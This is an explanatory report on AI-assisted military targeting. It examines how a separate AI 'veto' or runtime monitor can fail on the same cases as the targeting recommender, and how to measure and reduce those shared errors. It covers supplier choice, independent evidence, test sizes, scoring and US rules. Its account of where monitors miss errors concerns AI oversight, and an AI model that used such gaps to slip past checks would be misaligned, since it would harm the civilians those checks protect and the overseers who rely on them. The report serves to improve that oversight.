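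GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as one review by each model, and the difference of about four percentage points could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, also came from another developer, but it scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The scoring may have favoured GPT-5.4 too, because a program matched each finding to Korean descriptions of the errors and Claude had written many of its reviews in English.

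The main reason for caution is that Claude planted the errors on purpose. A recommender's wrong nominations are unintentional, and a veto built on the same base model could miss those more often than planted ones. In the medical-image experiments by Jin, Zhao and colleagues, where the errors were also unintentional, every model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models.

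Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces new false alarms. The outside models produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. Song attributed 187 of these to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of the 187 the reviewer had flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. A veto with different training could similarly hold up a strike on a lawful target because its training data didn't include that type of launcher.

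### From text to satellite images

None of these experiments tested a targeting system. A multiple-choice question has a short list of options and a fixed correct answer, and everything needed to answer it is in the question or the model's training. Identifying a target requires interpreting an image from a particular day together with records that may be wrong, and the correct answer can change, for example if a school moves into the building. The results for text apply most directly to a recommender or veto that reads reports, websites and intelligence notes.

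In the two tests of image recognition networks described earlier, nearly all the networks also did poorly on the same hard photographs or in the same poor conditions. But both tests used ordinary photographs, mostly taken from the ground, of objects that fill much of the frame.

Models for satellite images could share more or fewer errors than the models in these studies. Labelled images of military sites are scarce and often secret, so a recommender and a veto may have to learn from the same collection. But a military can also commission its own labels, which no public model was trained on, and reserve one set for the veto alone. The studies give good reason to doubt that two models are independent just because different companies made them, but they cannot establish the shared-cause fraction for a particular pair.

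### Which models Maven uses now

Palantir makes both Maven and the Collateral Concern Check, so the two could also run on the same base models. Maven included Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute led the Pentagon to declare the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

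Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that month that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, added Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. Users who build applications choose the model themselves (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

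Neither official said which model does which job, and the account of the Collateral Concern Check in Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't name a model either. The basic check may not need one, because it measures distances from the target to the entries on a list, which a program can do without any training. It would then share no learned mistakes with Maven, though it could still share bad records. The optional AI tools that look for civilians in documents, photographs and videos rely on trained models, so they could fail on the same cases as Maven.

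Changing Maven's language model may also leave its software for recognising vehicles and buildings unchanged, along with that software's errors. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir's documentation lists computer-vision detections and generative AI as separate capabilities.

When separate teams are free to choose the models for the recommender and the veto, they may pick the same one without noticing. If each team picks at random from four models, they will match a quarter of the time. But people tend to choose the fastest or most capable model for both jobs, which makes a match more likely. If 70 percent of teams prefer one model and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the chance rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52 percent.

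The Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, in addition to Google. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model because it might fall behind its competitors. Having a choice of models solves that problem, but a veto requires two models to judge the same target. A command that replaces Claude with ChatGPT everywhere still relies on a single model's judgment.

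### The case for one supplier

Officers are more likely to use a check that appears on the screen where they already work. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If that person had to copy every target into another company's system and wait one minute for each answer, checking alone would take almost 17 hours, whereas a company that supplies both systems can run the checks in the background.

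Separate systems also lose information between them. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was in a tool that was not linked to the target database. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems, which should leave fewer such gaps. If two suppliers numbered buildings even slightly differently, a hold could be attached to the wrong building.

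Corrections also spread faster when one company supplies both systems. If investigators find that an image model confuses dormitories with barracks, the company can correct the recommender and the veto in the same update. A second supplier would first need to learn of the problem, and secrecy rules or competition might delay that. A single supplier also cannot blame a rival's software when something goes wrong.

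Changing suppliers is slow and expensive. When the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who had learned to rely on it would take much longer than the technical work. Keeping a permanent second supplier would bring some of this expense every year, and a command might protect more civilians by spending the money on fresh images or more analysts.

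### The case against

A shared supplier can correct both systems easily, but it can also send a bad update to both at once. If it changes a shared definition so that more compounds count as military, the recommender nominates more schools as targets just as the veto stops objecting to them. In nuclear safety analysis, the supplier would be called a coupling factor. Its engineers can reduce the danger by updating the veto some weeks after the recommender, just as a nuclear plant can adjust its backup valve a week after the main one, but this also delays useful corrections.

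Outages are a less straightforward objection to sharing a supplier. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June after the US government imposed export controls on them. If one of those models had run both a recommender and its veto, both would have stopped, and no target would have gone ahead unchecked. With separate suppliers, the veto can stop while the recommender continues, and a commander in the middle of a campaign may decide to do without the veto. A shared outage can therefore be safer for civilians, unless staff fall back on old target lists without any check. The military has more reason to fear a shared outage, because it loses both systems at once. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the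 National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, lost access to one of the same models that month.

Commercial interest is harder to measure. Each justified hold by the veto is evidence that the recommender made a mistake, and a company that sells both may not want its customers to see many of them. It might set the veto to hold fewer targets, or count a hold as a false alarm when the facts are unclear. Palantir also has reasons to make the veto work well. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links its current emphasis on civilian protection to its need for support in a divided Washington, and another strike like the one in Minab would hurt that effort. A rival supplying the veto would have the opposite incentive, because every hold would make Palantir's product look worse, and it could sell a veto that stops too many lawful targets. Neither company should therefore be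 the only judge of which holds were justified. Some other industries require independent assessors for this reason.

Countries that buy from the same supplier can also share errors. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NATO has bought Maven and that Poland is introducing Palantir's software in every branch of its armed forces under a $300 million contract. If a Polish officer reviews a US target nomination with the same software, the second opinion may be less independent than it appears. *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European rival to Maven that runs hundreds of AI agents on the customer's own servers, but a buyer would still need to know which base models those agents use and where their training images came from.

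How much a second supplier would help depends on where the recommender's errors come from. Suppose that 100 of its 200 wrong nominations come from wrong records, 60 from mistakes that image models learn from a particular training collection, and 40 from the supplier's own definitions and code. Suppose also that the veto misses every error whose cause it shares with the recommender, and 5 percent of the rest.

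| Veto | Errors with a shared cause | Missed blocks, out of 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same supplier, same records and training images | 200 | 200 |
| Different supplier, same records and training images | 160 | 162 |
| Same supplier, separate records and training images | 40 | 48 |
| Different supplier, separate records and training images | 0 | 10 |

With these invented figures, a command that can afford only one change should keep its supplier and pay for separate records and images. If the supplier's definitions and code caused 160 of the errors instead of 40, changing suppliers would be better. Either way, a second company adds little if it licenses the same images, adapts the same base model and reads the same database.

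## Ways to make a veto fail differently, and what they cost

Designers can make a veto fail differently from the recommender by choosing a different supplier, giving the veto different evidence, having it look for different signs, or making it judge a site before it receives the recommender's answer. Each choice removes some shared causes of error but leaves others, and each has drawbacks. Engineers of self-driving cars and robots face similar choices when they build *runtime monitors*, programs that check during operation whether a machine has perceived its surroundings correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes these monitors as a safeguard in addition to the tests that developers run beforehand.

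### Different evidence

Some runtime monitors compare a system's output with data from a second sensor. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes one for software that marks the road in camera images. The monitor used a laser scanner to find the edges of the road near the vehicle and compared them with the road the software had marked. Another monitor used two cameras. If the software found an object in only one camera's image, it may have missed the object in the other.

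Checks of this kind work well for shapes and positions, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that simple sensor signals cannot adequately check what kind of thing an object is. A laser scanner can detect an obstacle in the road without identifying it. In targeting, people usually know that a building exists and need to know who uses it. A second sensor may catch wrong coordinates, but a veto needs evidence about the building's use to tell a school from a barracks.

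A fresh image provides some of this evidence and removes outdated records as a shared cause of failure. It requires satellite or drone time, and it does not help with civilian buildings that still look military from above. Civilian maps and humanitarian reports can identify such buildings because they record what a place is used for.

These sources have large gaps, however. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu, 2024), a study for UNICEF, reports that only about 7,000 of Kenya's estimated 33,000 schools have recorded coordinates. A veto that relied on those coordinates alone would miss almost four in five of the country's schools. In the ten African countries studied, many recorded positions were several hundred metres from the school. Governments sometimes entered the centre of a district when they did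 not know the exact location. A search within 100 metres of the target would miss a school recorded that far from its true position. A wider search might find it, but would also flag more lawful targets.

### A different question

The recommender looks for signs of military use, such as perimeter walls and parked trucks. If the veto looks for the same signs, a school in a former barracks can mislead both. A veto that looks for signs of civilian use, such as playgrounds, can notice features that the recommender ignored. The two systems then no longer share a reliance on military features, but errors in the evidence can still mislead both.

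Software can find schools in overhead images fairly reliably. Tingzon and colleagues' best models scored above 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding many schools with few false alarms. The study took its non-school images from built-up areas, because earlier studies had made the task too easy by using places such as forests and deserts. In some countries the models did slightly worse in cities, probably because hospitals, mosques and government buildings can look like schools. A veto that mistook a hospital for a school would still be right to hold the strike.

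This approach requires local training data and produces more false blocks. In *Signal from Space*, Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026) took a detector trained on American schools and tested it in Lesotho. It found 47 percent of the schools in the test images, and 70 percent of its alarms were wrong. After further training on 200 local images, it found 95 percent of the schools, and 16 percent of its alarms were wrong.

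Labelling 200 images is cheap by military standards. But the other buildings in the collection were hospitals, commercial buildings and the like, so the test does not show whether the detector can tell a school from a barracks. A developer would have to add barracks to the training images, including converted ones. Some bases also have sports fields or family housing, so a veto based on signs of civilian life will hold up strikes on some lawful targets.

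### Fixed rules beside a learned model

A fixed rule might hold every target within 200 metres of a site on the no-strike list, or every target whose record is more than five years old. Because such a rule isn't learned, it can't share learned mistakes with the targeting system, but it can still fail if the list, the dates or the coordinates are wrong.

Critics object that a simple rule is cruder than a learned check. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a simulated car. A learned model drove, while a simple check looked for obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake. The check's geometric rule guarantees that it detects any obstacle at least kx + b high, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the scanner and its settings. The researchers made the learned model overlook a parked obstacle in its lane. The car hit the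 obstacle in all ten runs without the check and in none with it.

With the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless, the car with the check finished only one run in ten because it braked unnecessarily. When the check also received the lane boundaries from the learned model, the car finished seven in ten, still without a collision. The simple rule was valuable because it did not repeat the learned model's error, and the lane boundaries made it much less crude.

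The source of that information matters, however. Bansal and colleagues proved that the check keeps its guarantee if the information comes from a function separate from the one it guards, as lane detection is separate from obstacle detection. It loses the guarantee if the information comes from an upstream function, meaning one whose output the guarded function also uses. If a fault in the upstream function has already corrupted the guarded one, then

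P(harm) = f₁ × f₃

Here f₁ is the probability that the guarded function's error causes harm if nothing stops it, and f₃ is the probability that the upstream fault also causes the check to fail. If the check does not depend on the upstream function, f₃ is zero. In targeting, the recommender's judgment may depend on upstream software that matches a radar signal to a building. If the veto relies on the same match, one wrong match can cause both to fail.

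The proof uses a weaker definition of independence than the statistical one. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds into the other, even if they read the same sensors, and in the experiment both were part of one learned model. The researchers also assumed that the sensors worked and that lane detection was correct. The proof therefore does not rule out fog or poor training data making both functions fail together.

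### Different makers, training data and base models

If a separate maker builds the veto with its own training images and base model, the two systems no longer share definitions, bad updates or mistakes learned from a common source. They can still fail together because of wrong records or sites that are hard for every model. The added costs include a second contract, a second set of labelled images and the computing time for another model.

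Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how much a separate base model can help. They added a monitor to a detector that finds people in photographs. The monitor predicts when the detector will miss someone and rejects those images, using the detector's internal signals together with those from DINO, a separately trained image model. With the monitor set to a target of 5 percent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all the ordinary test photographs.

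The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather. In these, the detector found 29.1 percent of the people on average, and 34.2 percent in the images the monitor accepted. A veto would be most useful in unfamiliar conditions, because the recommender is likely to err most there.

A monitor using DINO alone reached only 69.1 percent on the ordinary photographs, so most of the improvement depended on access to the detector's internal signals. But both monitors only predicted whether the detector would fail, and a veto that looks for civilians itself could benefit more from a separate base model.

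Giving up a shared starting model may also reduce accuracy. In Lesotho, a detector trained only on the 200 local images found 88 percent of the schools, compared with 95 percent for the one first trained on American schools, although slightly fewer of its alarms were wrong. If the recommender used the American model, a veto without it might still be the better choice, because avoiding shared errors could matter more than finding an extra seven percent of schools overall.

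### Holding fire when the evidence is weak

A veto can also hold a target when the evidence is old, missing or contradictory, even if it has found no sign of civilians. Machine learning researchers call a similar method classification with rejection, in which a model may decline to answer. This removes the serious shared error of treating a lack of evidence as proof that a site is military. The veto will still approve a target when the evidence is recent, complete and consistent but wrong, as with a good decoy. Holding targets also causes delay.

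The trigger for a hold should depend on more than the recommender's confidence scores. Detectors can be wrong with high confidence, and, as *TRIM* (2026) notes, a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate detection at all. In that case there is no low score to trigger a hold. The date of an image, the cloud cover over the site and a conflict between two records are better triggers because they don't depend on the recommender's output.

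A hold is less disruptive if it comes with a reason. In a second simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the check gave the car's planning software the overlooked obstacle's location, and the car got past it and finished in 29 of 39 runs. Similarly, if the reason given for a hold is that the only image is seven years old, staff know they need a new one.

### Judging before seeing the recommender's answer

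If the veto first receives the recommender's label, high confidence score and reasons, it may adopt the same conclusion. The risk is greater if the veto is a language model that treats the reasons as evidence. Designers can prevent this by withholding the label, score and reasons until the veto has recorded its own judgment. Even then, the two systems can still share data, training and the target's coordinates.

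The drawback is that the veto at first lacks information that could help it find a mistake. The recommender's reasons might reveal that it relied on an old photograph, and Zimmermann and colleagues found a detector's internal signals very useful for predicting its failures. A two-step procedure keeps most of the benefit of this information. The veto first judges the site on its own evidence, then receives the recommender's reasons and may add a hold but not remove one. Seeing the reasons therefore cannot cause more missed blocks, though it can cause more false ones.

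The veto also needs the name and address of the intended target, so that it can look up the location separately. If it receives only coordinates, it cannot detect that they belong to the wrong building. A separate lookup might have exposed the error in Belgrade.

### Who should build and assess the veto

Software engineers have long distinguished several ways a checking team can be independent. The usual reference is IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for testing whether a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, replaced the 2016 edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers to IEEE 1012 for definitions.

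The standard's three kinds of independence are technical, managerial and financial. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* explains what each requires, and a military could apply them to a veto as follows:

| Kind | What it requires | For a targeting veto |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the system form their own view of the problem and use their own tools, or test shared ones separately | Engineers from outside the recommender's team build the veto and choose their own test sites |
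| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to test, how and when | An office outside the targeting programme selects cases and reports to the commander and the developers at the same time |
| Financial | A separate organisation controls the budget | The programme cannot cut the veto's funding after an embarrassing result |

The strictest arrangement, called classical, has all three kinds of independence. For the Trident submarine programme, one US Navy laboratory developed the software and another checked it. In weaker forms, one organisation directs and pays both teams, or both belong to one company. If only Palantir's own staff assessed the Collateral Concern Check, they would have at best what the National Academies call internal independence, which would leave them open to pressure from colleagues and from the company's commercial interests.

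The US Air Force found that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. NASA nevertheless requires independent checks for human space flight, projects with significant radioactive material and projects that cost over $1 billion. According to NASA's *SWE-141*, these checks have their own funding and management. A NASA project that cost as much as Maven's contract ceiling would need these checks.

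These rules protect a checking team from pressure and give it a fresh view, but they do not make errors statistically independent.

### Three vetoes on the same nominations

An invented example can show how much the main choices matter. Suppose a recommender proposes 10,000 targets, of which 9,800 are lawful and 200 are civilian sites. It misidentified 120 of the civilian sites because its records and images were out of date, and the other 80 because it misread good evidence.

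The first veto comes from the same vendor as the recommender and uses the same data. It catches none of the 120 errors from outdated evidence and 10 percent of the misreadings. Because it rarely disagrees with the recommender, it blocks only 1 percent of lawful targets. The second veto comes from a different vendor but uses the same data. It catches half of the misreadings, but its different training brings new mistakes, so it blocks 2 percent of lawful targets.

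The third veto comes from the original vendor but has new images and civilian records, which are available for 90 percent of the nominations. When it has this evidence, it catches 90 percent of the errors from outdated evidence but only a quarter of the misreadings, because the vendor's software often misreads the new images too. It blocks 3 percent of the lawful targets it can check. Without new evidence, it can let the target through or hold it until the evidence arrives.

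| Veto | Civilian sites caught | Missed blocks | False blocks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same vendor, same data | 8 | 192 | 98 |
| New vendor, same data | 40 | 160 | 196 |
| Same vendor, new data, lets unchecked targets through | 115 | 85 | 265 |
| Same vendor, new data, holds unchecked targets until evidence arrives | 128 | 72 | 294, plus 951 delays |

New data causes the most false blocks in total but the fewest per civilian site caught. The first veto blocks about 12 lawful targets for every civilian site it catches, the second about five, and the third just over two.

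The ranking depends on why the recommender errs. With these catch rates, the new vendor would save more civilian sites than new data without holds only if at least 150 of the 200 errors were misreadings. A command therefore needs to investigate past errors before deciding what to buy.

### Slow evidence and the cost of upkeep

New evidence may often arrive too late or not at all, but it can be useful even if it covers only some targets. In the example, the veto with new data catches 128 sites if it has evidence for every nomination, and proportionally fewer if it has less. If it had evidence for only a third of the nominations and let the rest through, it would catch about 43, still more than the new vendor's 40.

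A command can also collect much of the evidence in advance, by loading civilian maps before a campaign and photographing fixed sites that have been on its lists for years. This works poorly for a launcher that appeared ten minutes ago, because the veto may have only a map and an old image of the area. For such targets, the command has to decide beforehand who may release a hold and on what grounds.

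Two different systems also cost more to maintain than two copies of one, because they need separate updates, tests and specialists. Engineers may have to add points at which the systems compare results, and Bishop warns that these can restrict how differently the two programs work. A veto needs few comparison points, because it only has to hold a target or let it pass. The connection can be as simple as in Canada's CANDU reactors, where two different computer systems each trigger their own shutdown mechanism and never have to agree on a result.

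Some of the extra spending also improves testing. Engineers can run both systems on the same old cases and investigate every disagreement, without first working out all the correct answers. In a reactor software experiment that Bishop reviewed, this method found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments it found only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, perhaps partly because the researchers used a majority vote to decide which program was wrong. The method cannot reveal an error that both systems make.

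## How to measure whether the veto shares the recommender's errors

To measure the conditional miss rate, testers have to run the veto on the recommender's wrong nominations and record the share it lets through. They can't calculate this rate from the two systems' separate error rates, which don't measure how often both fail on the same sites.

### Where to find the recommender's mistakes

Past mistaken strikes are the most realistic source of test cases. Testers can give the veto the images and records that existed on the day of the strike and check whether it would have held the target. They must leave out anything newer, because a corrected database entry would make the veto look better than it is, and a veto that searches the web could find news of the bombing. The training data of any recent language model probably also includes reports about the school in Minab.

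Few mistakes enter the official record, however. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths there at 91 to 167 and reports that US forces acknowledge five. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. Official reviews also record deaths, which can occur even when the target was correctly identified. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report on the bombing of Yemen. One of the two strikes hit a port, which can be a lawful target even if civilians work there, so the death toll alone does not show that anyone misidentified the site.

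Even a well-known case can be hard to classify. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The vehicle was real, so whether this was a wrong nomination depends on who judged it to be hostile and whose account the testers accept.

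Once a veto is in use, testing it on mistaken strikes also overstates its miss rate, because it has already failed to stop all of them. If the veto stops 120 of 200 wrong nominations and the other 80 become strikes, a test on those strikes will give a miss rate of 100 percent, although the actual rate is 40 percent.

Testing the veto on recommendations that officers later corrected has the opposite bias. Suppose officers reject 60 of 200 wrong recommendations, mostly obvious ones, and the veto misses six of those 60 and 74 of the other 140. A test on the 60 rejected recommendations gives a miss rate of 10 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent. The bias is greater if officers rejected some of them because the veto had flagged them.

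Testers who plant errors know the correct answer in each case and can produce as many cases as they like. They could put outdated entries into a copy of the target database, run both systems and keep as test cases the civilian sites that the recommender then nominates. If they instead labelled an ordinary school as a target and sent it straight to the veto, the recommender would have made no mistake, and the test would measure only how well the veto recognises ordinary schools. Testers can still plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

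Testers can also run the recommender on thousands of schools and clinics they already know are civilian, and keep the ones it mistakes for military sites as test cases. This saves them from investigating each case, but most well-documented sites are in friendly countries. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group) says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. The recommender could likewise make different mistakes in an enemy's country. A target database also probably contains few old military entries for friendly towns, so this method would rarely reproduce the mistake in Minab.

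### How many cases a test needs

If a veto misses a share p of the recommender's wrong nominations, it will catch n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the conditional miss rate is below 10 percent, testers need so many cases that a veto with a rate of 10 percent would catch them all at most 5 percent of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

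The veto must therefore catch 29 independent wrong nominations without a miss. Stricter limits require many more. The last column assumes that one nomination in 500 is wrong and that testers draw nominations at random.

| Conditional miss rate below | Cases needed, no misses | Cases needed, one miss | Nominations to check to find the cases with no misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 7,000 |
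| 10% | 29 | 46 | 14,500 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 29,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 149,500 |

A random sample avoids the biases of the other sources, but it requires a lot of work. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. To find 29 wrong nominations, testers might have to establish the truth about more targets than US forces hit in that whole campaign, which would take one analyst about eight years at an hour per nomination. A more accurate recommender makes the test take longer. If only one nomination in 5,000 is wrong, testers have to check about 145,000 to find 29.

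Investigators cannot measure shared errors by checking only the targets that the veto held, though this would take much less work. Suppose 29 of 14,500 nominations are wrong, and the veto holds about 300 targets, including 17 of the 29. Investigators who examine every hold will find the 17 errors the veto caught but none of the 12 it missed, because those are among the roughly 14,200 targets that both systems approved.

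Good vetoes will also often fail a test that allows no misses. A veto with a true conditional miss rate of 2 percent has a 56 percent chance of catching all 29 cases. If testers use 46 cases and allow one miss, the same veto's chance of passing rises to 77 percent.

Testers need far fewer cases to expose a bad veto than to validate a good one. Suppose a veto misses 5 percent of civilian sites in general, and testers give it ten civilian sites that the recommender wrongly nominated. If the veto's errors are independent of the recommender's, the chance that it misses three or more of the ten is only about 1 percent. If it misses 40 percent of the sites that the recommender gets wrong, that chance is 83 percent. A command could therefore start with ten cases and run a larger test only if the veto does well on them.

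### Many errors from one cause

These calculations don't hold if many of the wrong nominations have the same cause. Suppose all 29 come from one batch of outdated database entries. A veto that relies on the same entries will probably miss all of them, and a veto with fresh images may catch all of them, but either way testers have learned about only one cause.

A perfect score is weak evidence if the 29 cases come from five causes, each of which either always or never defeats the veto. Even if 45 percent of all such causes defeated the veto, a random sample of five would include none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵). Testers could therefore conclude, with about 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than 45 percent of causes defeat it.

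Cases with the same cause usually produce similar but not identical results. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cause and ρ is the correlation between the veto's results on two cases with the same cause. With five cases from each of six causes and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 cases provide about as much information as ten independent ones. If the veto catches all 30, testers can rule out only conditional miss rates above about 26 percent.

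Testers should record the cause of every wrong nomination and report the veto's results for each cause. They can then correct for a test whose mix of causes differs from the mix in service. Suppose the veto misses 80 percent of errors from outdated records and 20 percent of errors from misread images. In a test with 20 errors from outdated records and 80 from misread images, it misses 32 percent. If outdated records cause 60 percent of the recommender's errors in service and misread images cause the rest, it will miss 56 percent there.

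### Scoring the veto's benefits and costs

The conditional miss rate leaves out how often the recommender errs, how many lawful targets the veto blocks and how many people a mistake would kill. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three scores that cover more of this. They were writing about monitors for systems such as self-driving cars and landing drones. Evaluators first decide how to value the safety of each outcome and its contribution to the mission. They then average three differences over all the test cases:

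- *Safety gain* is the safety with the monitor minus the safety without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety of a perfect system minus the safety with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the mission value without the monitor minus the mission value with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest version, every error counts the same. Suppose 200 of 10,000 nominations are wrong, and the veto stops 120 of them along with 300 lawful targets. Its safety gain is 0.012, its residual hazard is 0.008, and its availability cost is 0.03. The conditional miss rate is the residual hazard divided by the hazard without a monitor, which is 0.008/0.02, or 40 percent.

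The separate scores are useful when a developer updates the recommender. In the earlier example, an update halves the wrong nominations but raises the conditional miss rate from 40 to 70 percent. Safety gain drops from 0.012 to 0.003, so a buyer who looked only at safety gain would think the update had made things worse, although residual hazard has fallen from 0.008 to 0.007.

Guerin and colleagues point out that many evaluations treat every error as equally harmful, often without stating this assumption. In targeting, the assumption can reverse the ranking of two vetoes. Suppose that nine of ten wrong nominations are civilian warehouses, where a strike would kill one person each, and the tenth is a school, where it would kill 150. A veto that catches only the warehouses misses 10 percent of the errors, but 150 people would be expected to die. One that catches only the school misses 90 percent,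 with nine expected deaths.

Safety gain can be negative, because a monitor's false alarm can cause harm, as when a veto blocks a strike on a missile launcher that is about to fire. The harm from delay also needs its own value, which is usually lower for fixed buildings than for moving targets.

All three scores are specific to the monitor, the recommender it checks and the conditions of use, so a vendor's scores with one recommender do not carry over to another.

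### Tracing both systems to their common points

An audit can find shared causes that have not yet led to an error. Auditors trace each system's inputs, records, training data, models and suppliers back to their origins and mark every point where the two trails meet. They often have to go back several steps, because sources with different names may have the same origin:

| What auditors trace | Common point that is easy to overlook |
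|---|---|
| Inputs | The veto has its own satellite image, but of coordinates that the recommender supplied |
| Records | The no-strike list is a separate file, but staff drafted it from the target database |
| Training data | Two contractors labelled their own images, but from the same labelling instructions |
| Base model | Two products have different names, but developers adapted both from one model |
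| Suppliers | Two companies built the systems, but a third company updates the map software in both |

Testing can easily miss a rare cause of wrong nominations. A cause that accounts for 2 percent of them has a 56 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 29 wrong nominations. An audit can find such a cause if the documents show traces of it. Auditors can also notice dangers that have not yet produced any cases, such as a single update that would change both systems overnight.

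The audit can miss shared errors. Two systems with no component in common can still fail on the same sites, because some sites are hard for every system. Suppliers may also hide where a model came from, or may not know. Auditors who relied on public statements would have counted the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' study as separate, and only a test on the same questions revealed the overlap.

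The two methods work best together. Testers can introduce an error at each common point and observe both systems. If the trails meet at the target database, testers could change the entries for 50 known schools to "naval facility" in a test copy. If the recommender nominates 48 of these and the veto lets 45 through, the database is a serious shared weakness. This test doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice, so a command still needs records of real mistakes.

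### What US rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to test a system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, and to make it robust enough to minimise failures. Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

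It does not require testers to measure whether a system and its check fail on the same cases. Testers could treat a veto as a critical safety feature, but they might test it only on its own. That would not reveal whether an update to the recommender had made its errors harder for the veto to catch.

The directive may not cover Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets and alert an operator to them, which is close to what Maven does, but Maven carries no weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, and concludes that this would require a new definition and a change in regulation.

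In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July.

The memorandum also covers national security uses of AI beyond weapons. It requires testing for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* lists independent evaluation, standard testing methods and a dedicated test range among the planned measures. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the standard methods will apply to high-security AI systems. A joint test of a recommender and its veto would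 fit naturally among these methods. Independent evaluation requires only that the evaluators be separate from the developers, so the evaluators could still test each system alone.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make such a test easier. Its section on autonomous weapons and military AI would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testers could then replay a case with the evidence available at the time. The Pentagon would also have to record system failures and near misses in one repository, which would give testers many more cases if it included wrong nominations that officers caught. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work as expected,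 and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

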